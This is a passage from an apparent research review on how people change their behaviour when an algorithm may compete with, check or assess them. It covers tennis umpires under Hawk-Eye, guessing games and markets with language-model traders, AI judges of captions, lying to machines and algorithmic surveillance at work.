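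In the seven tournaments before Hawk-Eye review, the share of close balls that umpires called in fell by about 0.6 percentage points a month. Once review began, it rose at about the same speed. The reversal suggests that Hawk-Eye changed something, but none of the explanations accounts for the earlier fall, which may be mostly noise because it covers only seven tournaments. If umpires happened to call unusually few close balls in by the end of that period, some of the later rise may have been a return to normal.

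The study also includes no matches in which a person reviewed the calls on video. The awkward choice after a wrong "out" call comes from the rules of tennis, and a human video referee would have created it too. The shift is therefore good evidence about being overruled in public under rules that treat two mistakes differently, but it doesn't show whether it matters that a machine did the overruling.

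The study would now be difficult to repeat at the top of the sport. According to *you still cannot be serious!*, from City St George's, 80 former line judges stayed on at Wimbledon in 2025 as on-court assistants but had no part in judging the ball.

### Deciding which mistake to make expensive

In tennis, the extra wrong "in" calls did limited harm because players could challenge them. Other workplaces may not allow such challenges. David Almog, another of the researchers, gave Kellogg Insight the example of a judge who decides whether to release defendants before trial. If an algorithm can overrule the judge's decision to release someone rated as dangerous, the judge may release fewer people.

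Officials in the Indonesian villages that Olken studied made a comparable adjustment, though it involved misconduct rather than error. They gave more jobs to relatives when they expected an audit. In both cases, checking led people to shift from behavior the checker could expose to behavior it could not.

An employer can sometimes restore the balance between the two kinds of mistake by checking both kinds of decision. In the earlier example, reviewing the payments an auditor had passed raised her loss for a missed fraud from 4 to 9, which lowered her threshold for flagging a payment from 20 to 10 percent. If the employer also reviewed the payments she flagged, and this raised her loss for a false accusation from 1 to 2.25, her threshold would return to 2.25 / (2.25 + 9) = 20 percent. She would have more reason to examine every payment closely, but no new reason to favour flagging or passing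 it. Tennis could have taken a step in the same direction by fixing in advance what happens after an overturned "out" call, so that the chair umpire had no decision to defend.

This is much harder to do in the judge's case, because nobody can count the wrongful detentions. A program that learns only from visible mistakes will expose wrongful releases far more often than wrongful detentions, even if its designers meant it to treat the two alike.

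## What people believe about the machine, and how sure they are of themselves

Most people who hear that an algorithm may be present know much less about what it will do than tennis umpires knew about how Hawk-Eye would handle a mistaken call, so they have to guess. Someone who expects the algorithm to be rational may stop betting on its mistakes, while someone who expects it to be predictable or obliging may try to exploit it. People's responses may also depend on how good they think they are.

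### A guessing game against chatbots

The Jena result is easiest to explain if people expect a program to reason better than a person. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, tested that expectation on 72 students. In groups of three, each player chose a number from 0 to 100, and whoever came closest to two thirds of the group's average won £3. The students played against two other students, and later against ChatGPT and Claude, two chatbots built on large language models.

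A player who expects the other two to average 50 would hit the target exactly by choosing about 29, because her own number counts in the average. If she expects them to work this out and choose 29, she should choose about 16. Each further step of reasoning multiplies the number by 4/7, so a player who expects unlimited reasoning from everyone chooses zero. A lower number therefore suggests she expects more reasoning from her opponents.

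Students chose 29 on average against other students and 23 against the chatbots (p = 0.004), and the share who chose zero rose from 4.2 to 15.3 percent. Half chose a lower number against the chatbots, by 18 on average, but more than a third chose a higher one, by 7 on average.

Of the 11 students who chose zero against the chatbots, six said the chatbots could reason their way to zero. Another four expected them to cooperate so that everyone could share the prize. Students who had solved simpler versions of the game chose zero more often than the rest, much as good reasoners reacted most strongly to programs in the Japanese forecasting experiment. The comparison between the two groups of students is shaky because the paper implies in one place that 12 students had solved the simpler versions and in another that 17 had.

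All the students played against people first, so some of the drop may reflect extra time to think about the game. In the three of four sessions where students had already played several other versions, the average choice fell by only 4.1 (p = 0.153), although the share of zeros still rose from 5.6 to 16.7 percent (p = 0.066).

The students who expected perfect reasoning from the chatbots were wrong. Barak and Costa-Gomes had given GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 the same game in February 2024, and both chose 50. Any number below 50 wins against two players who choose 50, so overestimating the chatbots didn't hurt the students' results. Traders can make a similar mistake without noticing, because someone who doesn't buy an overpriced share because she expects a program to refuse it never learns whether the program would have bought it.

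The students may have been responding more to their opponent's ability than to the fact that it was a machine. Barak and Costa-Gomes cite an experiment by Agranov and colleagues in which people chose lower numbers against graduate students than against undergraduates.

### Ninety experiments with computer players

March (2019), in *The Behavioral Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed 90 experiments in which people played against or alongside programs. People generally behaved more selfishly and more rationally than they did with other people, and often learned to exploit the programs.

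The selfishness is clearest in public goods games, where each player splits a budget between themselves and a project that benefits everyone. People contributed about half as much when the other players were programs. They had less reason to be generous, since no other participant received the programs' earnings.

The finding about rationality is harder to interpret because many participants knew how the program would play. In 19 of the 31 studies that used programs mainly to simplify the experiment, researchers fully explained the program's strategy to participants. These participants may have played better because they didn't have to guess what their opponents would do. March also describes a matching experiment by Chen and colleagues in which people behaved no differently with 39 other people than with 39 programs that imitated people.

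In an auction experiment by Teubner and colleagues, by contrast, people who bid against programs were less aroused and bid less than people who bid against other people. The programs repeated bids that people had made in an earlier session, but participants knew only that they were bidding against programs. This supports Farjam and Kirchkamp's suggestion that computers calm people down, at least when they know for certain that they face programs.

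Andreoni and Miller had people play the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. In some sessions, participants had a 50 percent chance of meeting a program that played tit-for-tat, which meant it cooperated first and then copied its partner's last move. People cooperated more in those sessions than in sessions without programs. Even a selfish player has a reason to cooperate with a partner who may cooperate in return.

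People are usually more selfish with machines, but uncertainty about a machine can make them more cooperative. The direction of the effect seems to depend on what they believe about the machine's strategy. Results in the trading experiments also seemed to vary with the kind of program people expected.

### When people think they can take advantage

In repeated games where one player's gain is the other's loss, people learned to exploit programs that played badly. They also beat some fairly sophisticated learning programs without knowing in advance how those programs worked. Most of these experiments gave people a lot of practice, often 100 rounds or more. Someone who hears about an algorithm for the first time has had no such practice but may still expect it to be predictable.

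*Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) reports nine experiments in which participants trusted AI partners to treat them well but were less willing to cooperate with them than with people. Participants were taking advantage of the good treatment they expected, rather than protecting themselves from a machine they feared.

People who are unsure whether a machine is involved may not behave this way. *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study in which people became less trusting, fair and cooperative when an AI made decisions for their partner, but behaved normally when they did not know whether an AI was involved. In Jena, by contrast, uncertainty was enough to change prices. Perhaps the possibility of one machine among five traders matters because it lowers everyone's hopes of reselling, while a vague suspicion gives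 people little reason to treat a partner worse.

Beliefs can also change without affecting behaviour. Normann and Sternberg (2021) studied collusion, in which firms avoid competing with one another, in experimental markets where one firm could use an algorithm. Knowing for certain that an algorithm was present made no significant difference to collusion, although participants seemed to see algorithms as more disruptive. Surveys of what people think about AI may therefore predict their behaviour poorly.

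People who believe that programs are easy to beat are right only some of the time. In an experiment by Das and colleagues, described by Bao and colleagues, people earned about 20 percent less from trading than the programs. In a later experiment by Peng and colleagues, fast programs beat people in one type of market and lost to them in the others. March cites a study in which people outperformed many simple learning programs but could not beat one that only imitated successful players.

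Someone who learned to outwit an older chatbot might be badly overconfident against a newer one, because language models keep changing. In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025), models followed familiar human rules of thumb in rock-paper-scissors and the prisoner's dilemma. They applied the rules more rigidly than people do and adapted less when the game changed, which should make them easier to exploit. But in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026), leading models won repeated rock-paper-scissors more often than 411 people did when both groups played against simple programs, some of which predicted an opponent's next move from earlier ones.

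### How language models trade

In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) tested six language models in a market where human traders often create bubbles. The share paid either 0.4 or 1.0 units each round, averaging 0.7, and cash earned 5 percent interest. After 30 rounds, each share converted to 14 units of cash. Since 14 units of cash also earn 0.7 a round, the share was worth 14 throughout. Each model market had 20 copies of the same model, and the researchers also ran 19 markets with people. They concluded that most of the models priced the share close to its value and were a poor substitute for human participants.

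Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, put 14 models in nearly the same market and reached a different conclusion. On average, prices rose above 14 and then fell back, as in human bubbles, and the models' trading showed familiar human biases. Both teams measured mispricing as the average squared gap between price and value. The square root of that figure gives a typical gap in units of cash:

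| Traders | Henning and colleagues | Ouyang and Sui |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.7 | 4.3 |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 | 5.3 |
| Most accurate model | 0.7 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 0.03 (DeepSeek V3) |
| Least accurate model | 5.1 (GPT-3.5) | 10.7 (Llama 3.1 70B) |
| People | 20.7 | not tested |

The two conclusions conflict less than they appear to, because language models can form bubbles and still price shares much more accurately than people do. Henning and colleagues compared models with people, while Ouyang and Sui compared models with the share's true value. Even the least accurate model in the later study had a typical gap about half that of people in the earlier study.

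The choice of models explains part of the remaining difference. Ouyang and Sui found severe mispricing with Llama 3.1 70B but almost none with the newer Llama 3.3 70B. But model choice cannot explain why Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o did much worse in one study than in the other, unless the companies changed the models without renaming them.

The prompts also differed. Ouyang and Sui's prompt described the model as a rational participant and stated that the share was worth exactly 14 at all times. The prompt from Henning and colleagues never stated the value so directly, and it warned that other traders might not make optimal decisions. That warning could have encouraged speculation, yet prices in their markets were closer to 14.

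Differences in the market rules may have mattered more. Henning and colleagues limited the prices traders could offer each round, while Ouyang and Sui's published prompt required only that prices be positive. A limit can slow a bubble, although people formed large bubbles despite one. Ouyang and Sui's prompt also showed prices from only the last three rounds, which may have drawn attention to recent trends. A researcher would have to change these features one at a time to find the cause.

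Ouyang and Sui showed that instructions can change prices. The average price appears to have been about 17 without extra instructions. It rose to 22.3 when they told the models to chase trends and fell to 15.4 when they told them to focus on the share's value. Other instructions, such as to follow the crowd, made almost no difference. Two trading programs built on the same language model could therefore behave quite differently, and a trader who is told only that an AI is present cannot tell which one she is trading against.

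Ouyang and Sui's evidence for human-like biases is uneven. The models' forecasts followed recent prices, which is a mistake when the true value never changes. When the price had just risen by 10 percent, the models expected a return over the next ten rounds that was about 4 percentage points higher. The evidence is weaker for the disposition effect, a tendency to sell shares that have gained in value and keep those that have lost. Ouyang and Sui treated the shares each model started with as if it had bought them for 14, the true value, so a "gain" on those shares meant a price above the true value, which is when a rational trader should sell.

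More reasoning doesn't necessarily bring prices closer to value. *Machine Spirits* (2026) reports experiments with Qwen3-14B, a model that can write out its reasoning before it answers or skip that step. Bubbles formed in all 20 markets with reasoning on and in none of the 40 with it off, though 90 percent of the traders were still provably biased without it. Reasoning may lead a model to consider reselling at a higher price, which could make it more likely to buy overpriced shares.

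The type of market matters as well. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) used a simpler double auction, without a long-lived share that traders could buy to resell. Prices usually settle quickly when people trade in such markets, but language models did worse. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), prices followed true value more closely as language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random. Beating random traders is a low standard, but it is the relevant one if the models do replace people who trade on noise.

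The belief that programs are rational is therefore accurate for some models in some markets, and it is often more accurate than the belief that people are rational. The Jena experimenters described their program, but a regulator who announced "AI traders" without describing them would be relying on whatever people already believed.

### Confidence before the machine arrives

A trader who thinks she is better than everyone else may ignore an announcement because she expects to sell before prices fall. Farjam and Kirchkamp asked participants before trading how they expected to rank against the others, and 62.5 percent expected to be average or better. That is only moderate overconfidence, since the figure includes people who rated themselves exactly average.

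Mispricing was greater when the buyer was more confident and the seller less confident. This may be because overpriced shares tend to pass from people who doubt they can time the market to people who are sure they can. Farjam and Kirchkamp call the evidence for both patterns strong or very strong, but write in their discussion that they found no systematic effect of overconfidence. They may mean only that the traits do not form a simple overall pattern, since their estimates do support a link.

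The researchers asked about confidence before trading began, so the bubbles could not have caused it. But something else may have caused both, such as a poor understanding of the market, which can make people overpay and may have been more common among overconfident participants.

The results also don't show whether confident people respond less to an announcement. The statistical model has no term for the interaction between confidence and the announcement, so it assumes that the announcement reduces mispricing by the same amount however confident the traders are. The researchers could test this by adding one, although 12 markets per group might be too few for a clear answer.

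Other research on confidence and bubbles has had mixed results. Farjam and Kirchkamp cite several experiments in which overconfident traders produced larger bubbles or traded more, and two studies that found little or no connection. They suggest that different ways of measuring overconfidence may explain the disagreement.

According to Bao and colleagues, Hanaki and colleagues used the Japanese design in which some participants trade with programs, and found that people who were more confident in their short-term forecasts performed worse. Overconfidence may have led them into bad trades, but the correlation could also arise because confused participants were both surer of their forecasts and worse at trading.

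In the fact-checking experiment, overconfidence led people to overrule the AI. The same overconfidence could also weaken the effect of telling overseers that an AI will check their work, because an overseer who is sure she is right does not expect it to find mistakes.

### Confidence that follows events

Confidence can also change during trading. Ahrens and colleagues used a similar market with a program that traded at fundamental value, and measured overprecision from the ranges people gave for future prices. Bao and colleagues report that overprecision tended to rise and fall with prices.

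This suggests that bubbles may reinforce themselves, because rising prices make traders surer of their forecasts, and surer traders may be willing to pay more. An announcement that prevents the first rise could also keep confidence down, even if hearing about the program did not directly change how people saw themselves. This link between the two findings is a guess, because Ahrens and colleagues studied how prices affect confidence, not how an announcement does.

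Telling people that they may be competing with a program could change their answers about their rank without changing how they judge their own skill. Suppose a trader thinks she has a 60 percent chance of doing better than each of five other people, so she expects to beat three of them. She then hears that there is an even chance that one of the five is a program, which she is certain she could not beat. She now expects to beat 4 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 2.7 traders, so her expected rank has dropped even though her opinion of her own skill is the same.

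If she thought the program was easy to exploit and was sure she would beat it, she would expect to beat 4 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1 = 3.2 opponents. The same announcement would then make her look more confident. Researchers who ask people only what rank they expect could mistake a belief about the machine for a change in self-confidence.

A better experiment would ask participants how much they expect to earn, how they think they rank and how precise they think their forecasts are. It would ask before the announcement, right after it and again after trading. The first answers would show whether confident people respond differently. A change between the first and second answers, compared with a group that heard no announcement, would show whether the news affected confidence. Any later change could also come from prices, profits or the machine's trades. Until researchers separate these stages,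 the evidence that confidence affects trading is better than the evidence that expecting a machine affects confidence.

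## Whether an AI checker affects people differently from a human one

The study of tennis umpires had no human reviewer for comparison, so it can't show whether umpires changed their calls because a machine could overrule them or because anyone could. To find out, researchers have to give some people an AI checker and others a human one, and keep the rest of the check the same.

Even then, the result needs careful reading. If Q is the quality of someone's work, then

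Q(AI checker) − Q(human checker) = [Q(AI checker) − Q(no checker)] − [Q(human checker) − Q(no checker)]

When people do worse work under an AI checker than under a human one, the AI may have made them careless, or the human may have made them more careful while the AI changed nothing. Most of the studies have no unchecked group to distinguish these explanations, so they are more useful to an employer who wants to replace human inspectors than to one who currently checks nothing.

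### Captions for a chatbot or a graduate student

In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) paid 208 Americans on the online platform Prolific to write captions of 150 to 400 characters for 20 pictures of everyday scenes, such as a vendor squeezing oranges. The researchers told 105 participants that ChatGPT would judge their captions and 103 that a graduate student would. Neither group knew about the other, and participants saw an on-screen reminder of who their judge was in every round.

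The judges gave each caption up to three points each for interest, effort and accuracy. Participants earned $8 for taking part and $1 for every caption in the top 30 percent for its picture. Both kinds of judge eventually scored all the captions, so the researchers could compare the two groups on the same scales.

| | ChatGPT as judge | Graduate student as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 251 characters | 229 characters |
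| Average time per caption | 85 seconds | 94 seconds |
| Captions with pasted text | 20.1 percent | 10.4 percent |
| Average score from ChatGPT (out of 9) | 6.05 | 6.32 |
| Average score from graduate students (out of 9) | 5.07 | 4.97 |

People wrote an average of 22 more characters for the AI judge than for the human one, and in less time. ChatGPT gave the captions written for the AI judge lower scores than the others, but the graduate students gave them slightly higher ones. Length explains much of this disagreement, because another 100 characters added about 1 point to the students' scores but only half a point to ChatGPT's. The extra 22 characters should therefore have earned about 0.22 points from the students, but the actual advantage was only 0.10. At equal length, both ChatGPT and the students scored captions for the AI judge lower, by 12 to 21 percent of a standard deviation.

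Comparing captions of equal length has a drawback, because people wrote captions of different lengths depending on who was judging. Someone who buys a longer and slightly better caption has little reason to care that it is poor for its length. The comparison may also match different kinds of people, since a 240-character caption is longer than average among people judged by a human and shorter than average among people judged by ChatGPT. The results are better evidence that people put less care into each sentence than that their captions were worse overall.

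The researchers used pasted text as a sign of outside help, including from chatbots. Pasting explains the time saved, because the groups did not differ in time on captions without pasted text, which took nearly three times as long. It does not explain the lower quality at equal length, since captions with outside help tended to be better.

The near doubling in pasting may depend on only a few people. The groups differed by roughly 208 pasted captions, which about ten people could produce by pasting every time, and 26 participants pasted in at least 18 of the 20 rounds. The reported p-values for length, time and pasting are all below 0.0001, but they appear to have been calculated as if each person's 20 captions were independent. The estimates of quality at equal length do account for captions coming from the same person.

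Workers judged by a human may have good reason to hide outside help. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), human evaluators marked workers down more for following three extra AI recommendations than for giving one wrong answer.

A belief that ChatGPT is a lenient judge can't explain the results, because the bonuses depended on rank among captions scored by the same judge. If the researchers had paid for every score of at least 7, someone who expected generous marks could have stopped trying early. But adding two points to every caption doesn't change which ones are in the top 30 percent. The results could still reflect a belief that ChatGPT scores partly at random, which would make polishing a caption less worthwhile, or beliefs about which qualities the judge prefers. Almog and colleagues suggest that participants expected human judges to like concise captions.

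The AI judge was GPT-4o, the most advanced ChatGPT model when the experiment ran in November 2024. People who know what newer models can detect might take more care. Employers will still be tempted to use AI judges to save money. Scoring the captions with ChatGPT cost $11.67 plus a day of programming, compared with $6,480 for graduate students.

### Showing a machine what it seems to want

Job applicants also adjust to the assessor they expect. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies with 13,342 participants in total. In one study, 513 people imagined applying to a college and described how they would approach a task. Those who expected an AI assessor rated themselves as more analytical than those who expected a human one (6.00 vs. 5.59 on a seven-point scale, or 0.44 standard deviations) and less intuitive (4.20 vs. 4.82).

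Another study in the series did include people who expected no assessment. They rated their own analytical thinking at 5.42, compared with 5.60 for people who expected a human assessor and 5.85 for people who expected an AI. Expecting a human assessor therefore raised the rating by 0.18, and expecting an AI raised it by 0.43. More than half of the increase in the AI group was specific to the assessor being an AI, and the rest was a response to being assessed at all.

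These answers had no consequences for the people who gave them. In a more realistic test, 1,789 people applied to join a paid research pool by ranking eight qualities, four analytical and four intuitive, by how well each described them. The ranks of the four analytical qualities could add up to anything from 10, if an applicant put them all first, to 26, if they were all last. The median total was 16 for applicants assessed by an algorithm and 18 for those assessed by a person, a difference equivalent to moving one analytical quality up two places. The effect is small, but it appeared again in three similar studies.

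Goergen and colleagues think people believe that AI values analysis over intuition, and they tested this by changing the belief. When they asked applicants to write down why an algorithm might be able to focus on emotions and intuition, the applicants presented themselves as even less analytical than people with a human assessor. This is strong evidence that beliefs about the assessor matter, although by asking this the researchers also gave applicants a hint about which qualities to emphasize.

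Applicants who heard that an AI would assess them first and a human would make the final decision fell between the other two groups, so adding a person to the process did not remove the effect.

Small changes of this kind can affect who gets a job. If an employer accepted only people who rated their analytical approach above 6, 27 percent of participants would have passed with an AI assessor but not with a human one. Some people's ratings would cross 6 just because they answered the same questionnaire twice, so the AI did not cause all of these changes.

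### Lying to a person and lying to a machine

Overseers sometimes have to report on their own work, such as by confirming that they read a file, so it matters whether people lie more readily to machines than to other people. In *Honesty in the Digital Age*, Cohn, Gesche and Maréchal (2022) asked students in Zurich to toss a coin ten times at home and report the results. Each successful toss paid 2 Swiss francs, and nobody could prove that a particular student had lied.

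The researchers could still estimate how much each group cheated. About half of honest tosses succeed. If students misreport a share m of their failures, the share of successes they report is

p = 0.5 + 0.5m, so m = 2p − 1.

Students who reported to a person in a voice call claimed success about 53.8 percent of the time, which implies that they lied about 7.6 percent of their failures. According to the working-paper version, the estimated share of failures lied about was 11.8 percent for students who typed their results to a person in a chat, 20.2 percent for those who spoke to an automated voice system and 23.4 percent for those who filled in an online form. The two human channels did not differ significantly from each other, and neither did the two machine channels, so whether students reported to a person mattered more than whether they spoke or typed.

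The pattern of lies suggests that students cared about appearing honest. If everyone told the truth, 5.5 percent would be expected to report eight or more successes. Among students who reported to a machine, 20.9 percent claimed that many, compared with 8.4 percent of those who reported to a person. Claims of six or seven successes, which look much less suspicious, were about equally common in both groups. In a second experiment with 380 students, those who had claimed more successes were more likely to choose the online form over a call for their next report.

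None of these machines checked anything, but *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (Protte and Mir Djawadi, 2025) added a real risk of punishment. Each of 170 students in Paderborn privately drew a card numbered from 1 to 6 and reported the number. One student per session won €15 times the reported number, subject to a check by either the experimenter or an algorithm.

Higher claims were more likely to trigger a check, and bigger lies were more likely to bring a penalty. Nearly all the cards showed a 2. A student who drew a 2 and reported it honestly would win €30. If she reported a 6, she had a 60 percent chance of a check and then a two-in-three chance of a penalty. She would therefore have a 40 percent chance of winning only €15 and a 60 percent chance of winning €90, for an average of €60. Lying as much as possible paid best on average, but only half of the students knew the rules that made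 this true.

| Checker and rules | Honest | Lied, but not to the maximum | Reported a 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, rules known | 52 percent | 35 percent | 13 percent |
| Algorithm, rules known | 51 percent | 39 percent | 10 percent |
| Person, rules hidden | 60 percent | 19 percent | 21 percent |
| Algorithm, rules hidden | 42 percent | 11 percent | 47 percent |

With known rules, students treated the two checkers almost identically. With hidden rules, those who lied told bigger lies to the algorithm than to the human, averaging 3.7 steps rather than 3.1. The difference is fairly large (0.75 standard deviations), but it is barely significant (p = 0.044) and based on only 39 liars. The share of students who lied did not differ significantly across the four groups.

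If this result holds up, an employer could make people treat an AI checker much like a human one by explaining how it works. The result also suggests that the coin-toss finding may not apply where people know they could be caught. However, the experimenter still had to look at the card when the algorithm was the checker, so students who lied to the algorithm faced some human judgement.

### A machine next in line, or watching

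Machines can also affect effort by replacing the colleagues who would otherwise see someone's work. In *Peer effects in an automated world*, Corgnet, Hernán-González and Mateo (2023) found that people who worked with algorithms produced less than people who worked only with other people, especially when the team shared its earnings.

The 2019 working paper *Rac(g)e Against the Machine?* uses this design. Teams of three took turns filling in a coloured pattern, with 12 seconds per worker. Half of the 192 participants worked in all-human teams, and the other half had a robot in their team, a program that worked as well as the average person. People with a robot in their team earned slightly less for the team than people in all-human teams. The difference was about 8 cents per five-minute round, in which a perfect worker would have earned roughly 368 cents.

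The difference was larger for people in the middle of the line, who had either a person or a robot after them. When the team shared its earnings, they produced about 35 cents more if the next worker was a person, but the difference was 5 cents and not significant when everyone kept their own earnings. So a human observer did not clearly raise effort unless the observer also lost money from poor work. The 35-cent estimate comes from 68 observations, and people with a human after them always had a robot before them, which may also have affected their work.

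In *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy*, Schlund and Zitek (2024) had groups of students meet on Zoom to think of themes for an amusement park while either a research assistant or an "AI Technology Feed" watched them. The feed was really an account the researchers had set up. After three minutes, the observer told every group that it was not producing enough ideas. Each student then had five minutes to invent attractions alone.

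In the first version, with 157 students, those monitored by the supposed AI produced 6.1 ideas and those monitored by the assistant produced 8.4, a difference of 0.52 standard deviations. About 31 percent of the AI group criticised the surveillance afterwards, compared with 7 percent of the assistant group. Because the assistant had delivered the message in person and the AI had sent it in writing, the researchers used written messages for both groups in a second version with 117 students. The gap shrank to 0.43 standard deviations (6.2 ideas against 7.7).

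These students produced less for an AI, whereas the caption writers produced more. The caption writers could earn a bonus, and nobody criticised their work while they wrote. The students had no bonus for ideas and had just received a reprimand. A reprimand may be more irritating from a machine that seems unable to tell thinking from idleness. The Zoom experiments may therefore show how people react to an AI's criticism more than to its presence.

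### Shame, guesses about rewards and lost autonomy

The most familiar explanation is that people feel less shame in front of a machine. The coin tosses support this, and so does a survey at the end of the caption experiment, in which participants said they were more pleased by a high score from a human judge than by one from ChatGPT (4.41 against 4.09 out of 5). But if shame were the only cause, there should also have been a difference in Paderborn when students knew the rules, and there was none.

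Shame also depends on who hears about the mistake, as the effort model can illustrate. Suppose an overseer suffers a loss of 10 when a mistake goes uncorrected and 20 when a human reviewer catches it, which happens half the time. Her average loss per mistake is then 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 15. A program that catches 80 percent of mistakes and tells only her might lower the loss from being corrected to 12, making the average 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 12 = 11.6. She would then have less reason to be careful than before, even though the program catches more mistakes. If it also reports each mistake to her manager and the loss from being corrected returns to 20, the average rises to 18.

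Hawk-Eye checked umpires' calls by machine, but a stadium full of people saw the mistakes it found. Workplace programs that send their findings to a manager also have a human audience, so in this respect they are more like Hawk-Eye than like an online form in Zurich.

Beliefs about what the machine rewards have better experimental support, because Goergen and colleagues changed the belief and behaviour changed with it. Such beliefs could also explain why people wrote longer captions for ChatGPT, though nobody asked the caption writers what they thought it preferred. Shame would imply that people try less hard for a machine, but under this explanation they may try just as hard to impress it in a different way.

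Lost autonomy explains complaints better than it explains performance. Students who believed an AI was watching felt 0.70 standard deviations less autonomous. Students who felt less autonomous were more likely to criticise the surveillance, but they did not produce fewer ideas than others under the same observer. In a further study by Schlund and Zitek, 814 people imagined working in a call centre. An algorithm made them feel less autonomous than a human did when its purpose was to evaluate them, but not when it was to help them improve. An employer could therefore reduce resentment by using algorithms to help workers improve rather than to evaluate them, though this may do little for the quality of their work.

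### From workers to overseers

Most participants in these experiments were students, applicants or online workers. They wrote captions, described themselves or reported coin tosses, and nobody measured how often they approved something they should have rejected. The results are therefore weak evidence on whether a radiologist would miss fewer tumours under an AI checker than under a human one. Overseers are also usually identified by name and held responsible for their decisions, which may matter more to them than whether a human or an AI checks them.

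The findings probably apply best to the parts of an overseer's job that resemble these tasks. Many overseers have to explain their decisions in writing, for example. If an AI reviews those explanations, an auditor may write longer and more analytical ones, perhaps with a chatbot's help, without examining the accounts any more closely. This would be a particular problem under process accountability, because the written explanation may be the only evidence of how she reached her decision.

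The experiments on lying apply to an overseer who claims to have read files that she skipped, but not to one who misreads a file while doing her best. Telling her exactly what the program checks might make her treat it more like a human auditor. But she would also learn what the program overlooks, and the village officials in Indonesia showed how people can use that knowledge.

*Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) reports a field experiment with working overseers, analysts at Peru's environmental enforcement agency, who received their cases from either a manager or an algorithm. With the algorithm, the share of cases they finished on time fell by 5 percentage points. But the algorithm only assigned cases and did not check the analysts' work. Managers had used their own discretion in matching cases to analysts, so timeliness may have fallen because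 the algorithm assigned less suitable cases, not because the analysts were less motivated. Suggesting a completion date for a case raised timely completion by about 4 percentage points.

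## Named and accountable overseers compared with anonymous traders

The traders in Jena and the caption writers on Prolific did not have to put their names to their work, but most overseers do. A radiologist signs her report, a judge's name is on the bail order, and if something goes wrong later, someone will ask them why. Results from anonymous markets could therefore be a poor guide to how overseers behave in a hospital or a court.

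### What changes with a signature

Umpires and radiologists can be held accountable by name for their mistakes, while an anonymous trader who pays too much for a share only loses money.

| | Anonymous trader | Tennis umpire | Radiologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who learns of a mistake? | perhaps only the trader | players, crowd and employer | the patient, and possibly managers or a jury |
| Who bears the cost? | the trader | the players, and the umpire through embarrassment or a damaged career | mainly the patient, and the radiologist if someone sues |
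| Can the person stay out? | yes, by not trading | no, every ball needs a call | rarely |
| Do other people correct the mistake? | often, by trading the price back towards value | if a player challenges | only if somebody reads the scan again |
| Does the truth come out? | yes, by the last round | within seconds of a challenge | sometimes, months later |

Six people jointly set the price in a Jena market, so a few alert traders can make up for several careless ones by selling whenever the price is too high. The smaller bubbles could therefore have come from only one or two people in each market trading differently. Radiologists working alone don't correct for one another in this way. If an announcement makes one radiologist in six more careful, the other five still miss as many tumours as before.

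Some of a radiologist's mistakes are also more likely to come to light than others, as with judges who detain defendants. A missed tumour will probably grow until somebody finds it, but few patients complain about a follow-up scan that turns out to be clear. A radiologist is therefore more likely to have to answer for the missed tumour.

### A comparison that changes two things

The main groups discussed so far differ in whether they are anonymous or named, and in whether a machine competes with them or checks them. Financial analysts and property investors add the remaining combination, named people who compete with a machine.

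| | A machine competes with them | A machine checks them |
|---|---|---|
| **Anonymous** | traders in Jena and Newcastle; students who played a guessing game against chatbots | caption writers judged by ChatGPT; students in Paderborn whose reports an algorithm might check |
| **Named** | financial analysts; property investors | tennis umpires; radiologists whose files keep an AI's finding |

Some of these placements are approximate. The Paderborn students knew the experimenter would look at their card, so they were not fully anonymous. Property investors put their names on deeds but may not have to justify each purchase to anyone. The radiologists are overseeing a machine, since they see the AI's finding before they decide. But the file also lets other people compare their decisions with that finding later.

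The Jena traders were anonymous and faced a possible competitor, while the tennis umpires were named and had their calls checked. Mispricing was about 28 percent smaller when traders thought a program might be present, and umpires made about 8 percent fewer mistakes under review, a change that could be due to chance. Because the two groups differ in both respects, the gap between these figures doesn't show that being named weakens the effect. Being named might make people more careful while being checked leads them to relax, or the reverse, and the comparison shows only the combined result. The percentages also measure different things, prices in one case and individual calls in the other.

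Researchers could repeat the Jena experiment, changing only two things: showing each trader's name beside every offer and having participants explain their trades in a discussion afterwards. In tennis, they could change only who sees Hawk-Eye's verdicts, sending them privately to the umpire instead of showing them on the screen. Until someone runs such tests, the best evidence comes from studies of named competitors and from experiments that vary how accountable people are.

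### Analysts and property investors

Financial analysts publish company profit forecasts under their own names, and anyone can check them against the profits companies later report. Analysts now compete with AI and large new datasets. Grennan and Michaely (2021) found that analysts whose stocks were more exposed to big data were more likely to put their effort into soft skills, switch to other stocks or leave the profession. Grennan's *AI and High-Skilled Work* also lists findings that analysts hold more meetings with company managers and ask different questions on earnings calls. The evidence on whether they work harder is mixed.

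The consensus forecast, which combines the predictions of many analysts, improved. But accurate analysts were especially likely to leave, which makes it hard to infer from averages how competition affects any one person. Suppose three analysts have typical errors of 4, 6 and 8, an average of 6. If the best one leaves and the other two improve to 5.5 and 7.5, the average error rises to 6.5 even though both remaining analysts got better.

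Property investors also moved to where they had an advantage. Raymond (2025), in *The Market Effects of Algorithms*, studied the US housing market when housing records went from paper to digital, which made it cheaper to value houses by algorithm. Investors who used algorithms entered the market, but those who relied on human judgement stayed and shifted towards other kinds of houses, where their judgement was still useful.

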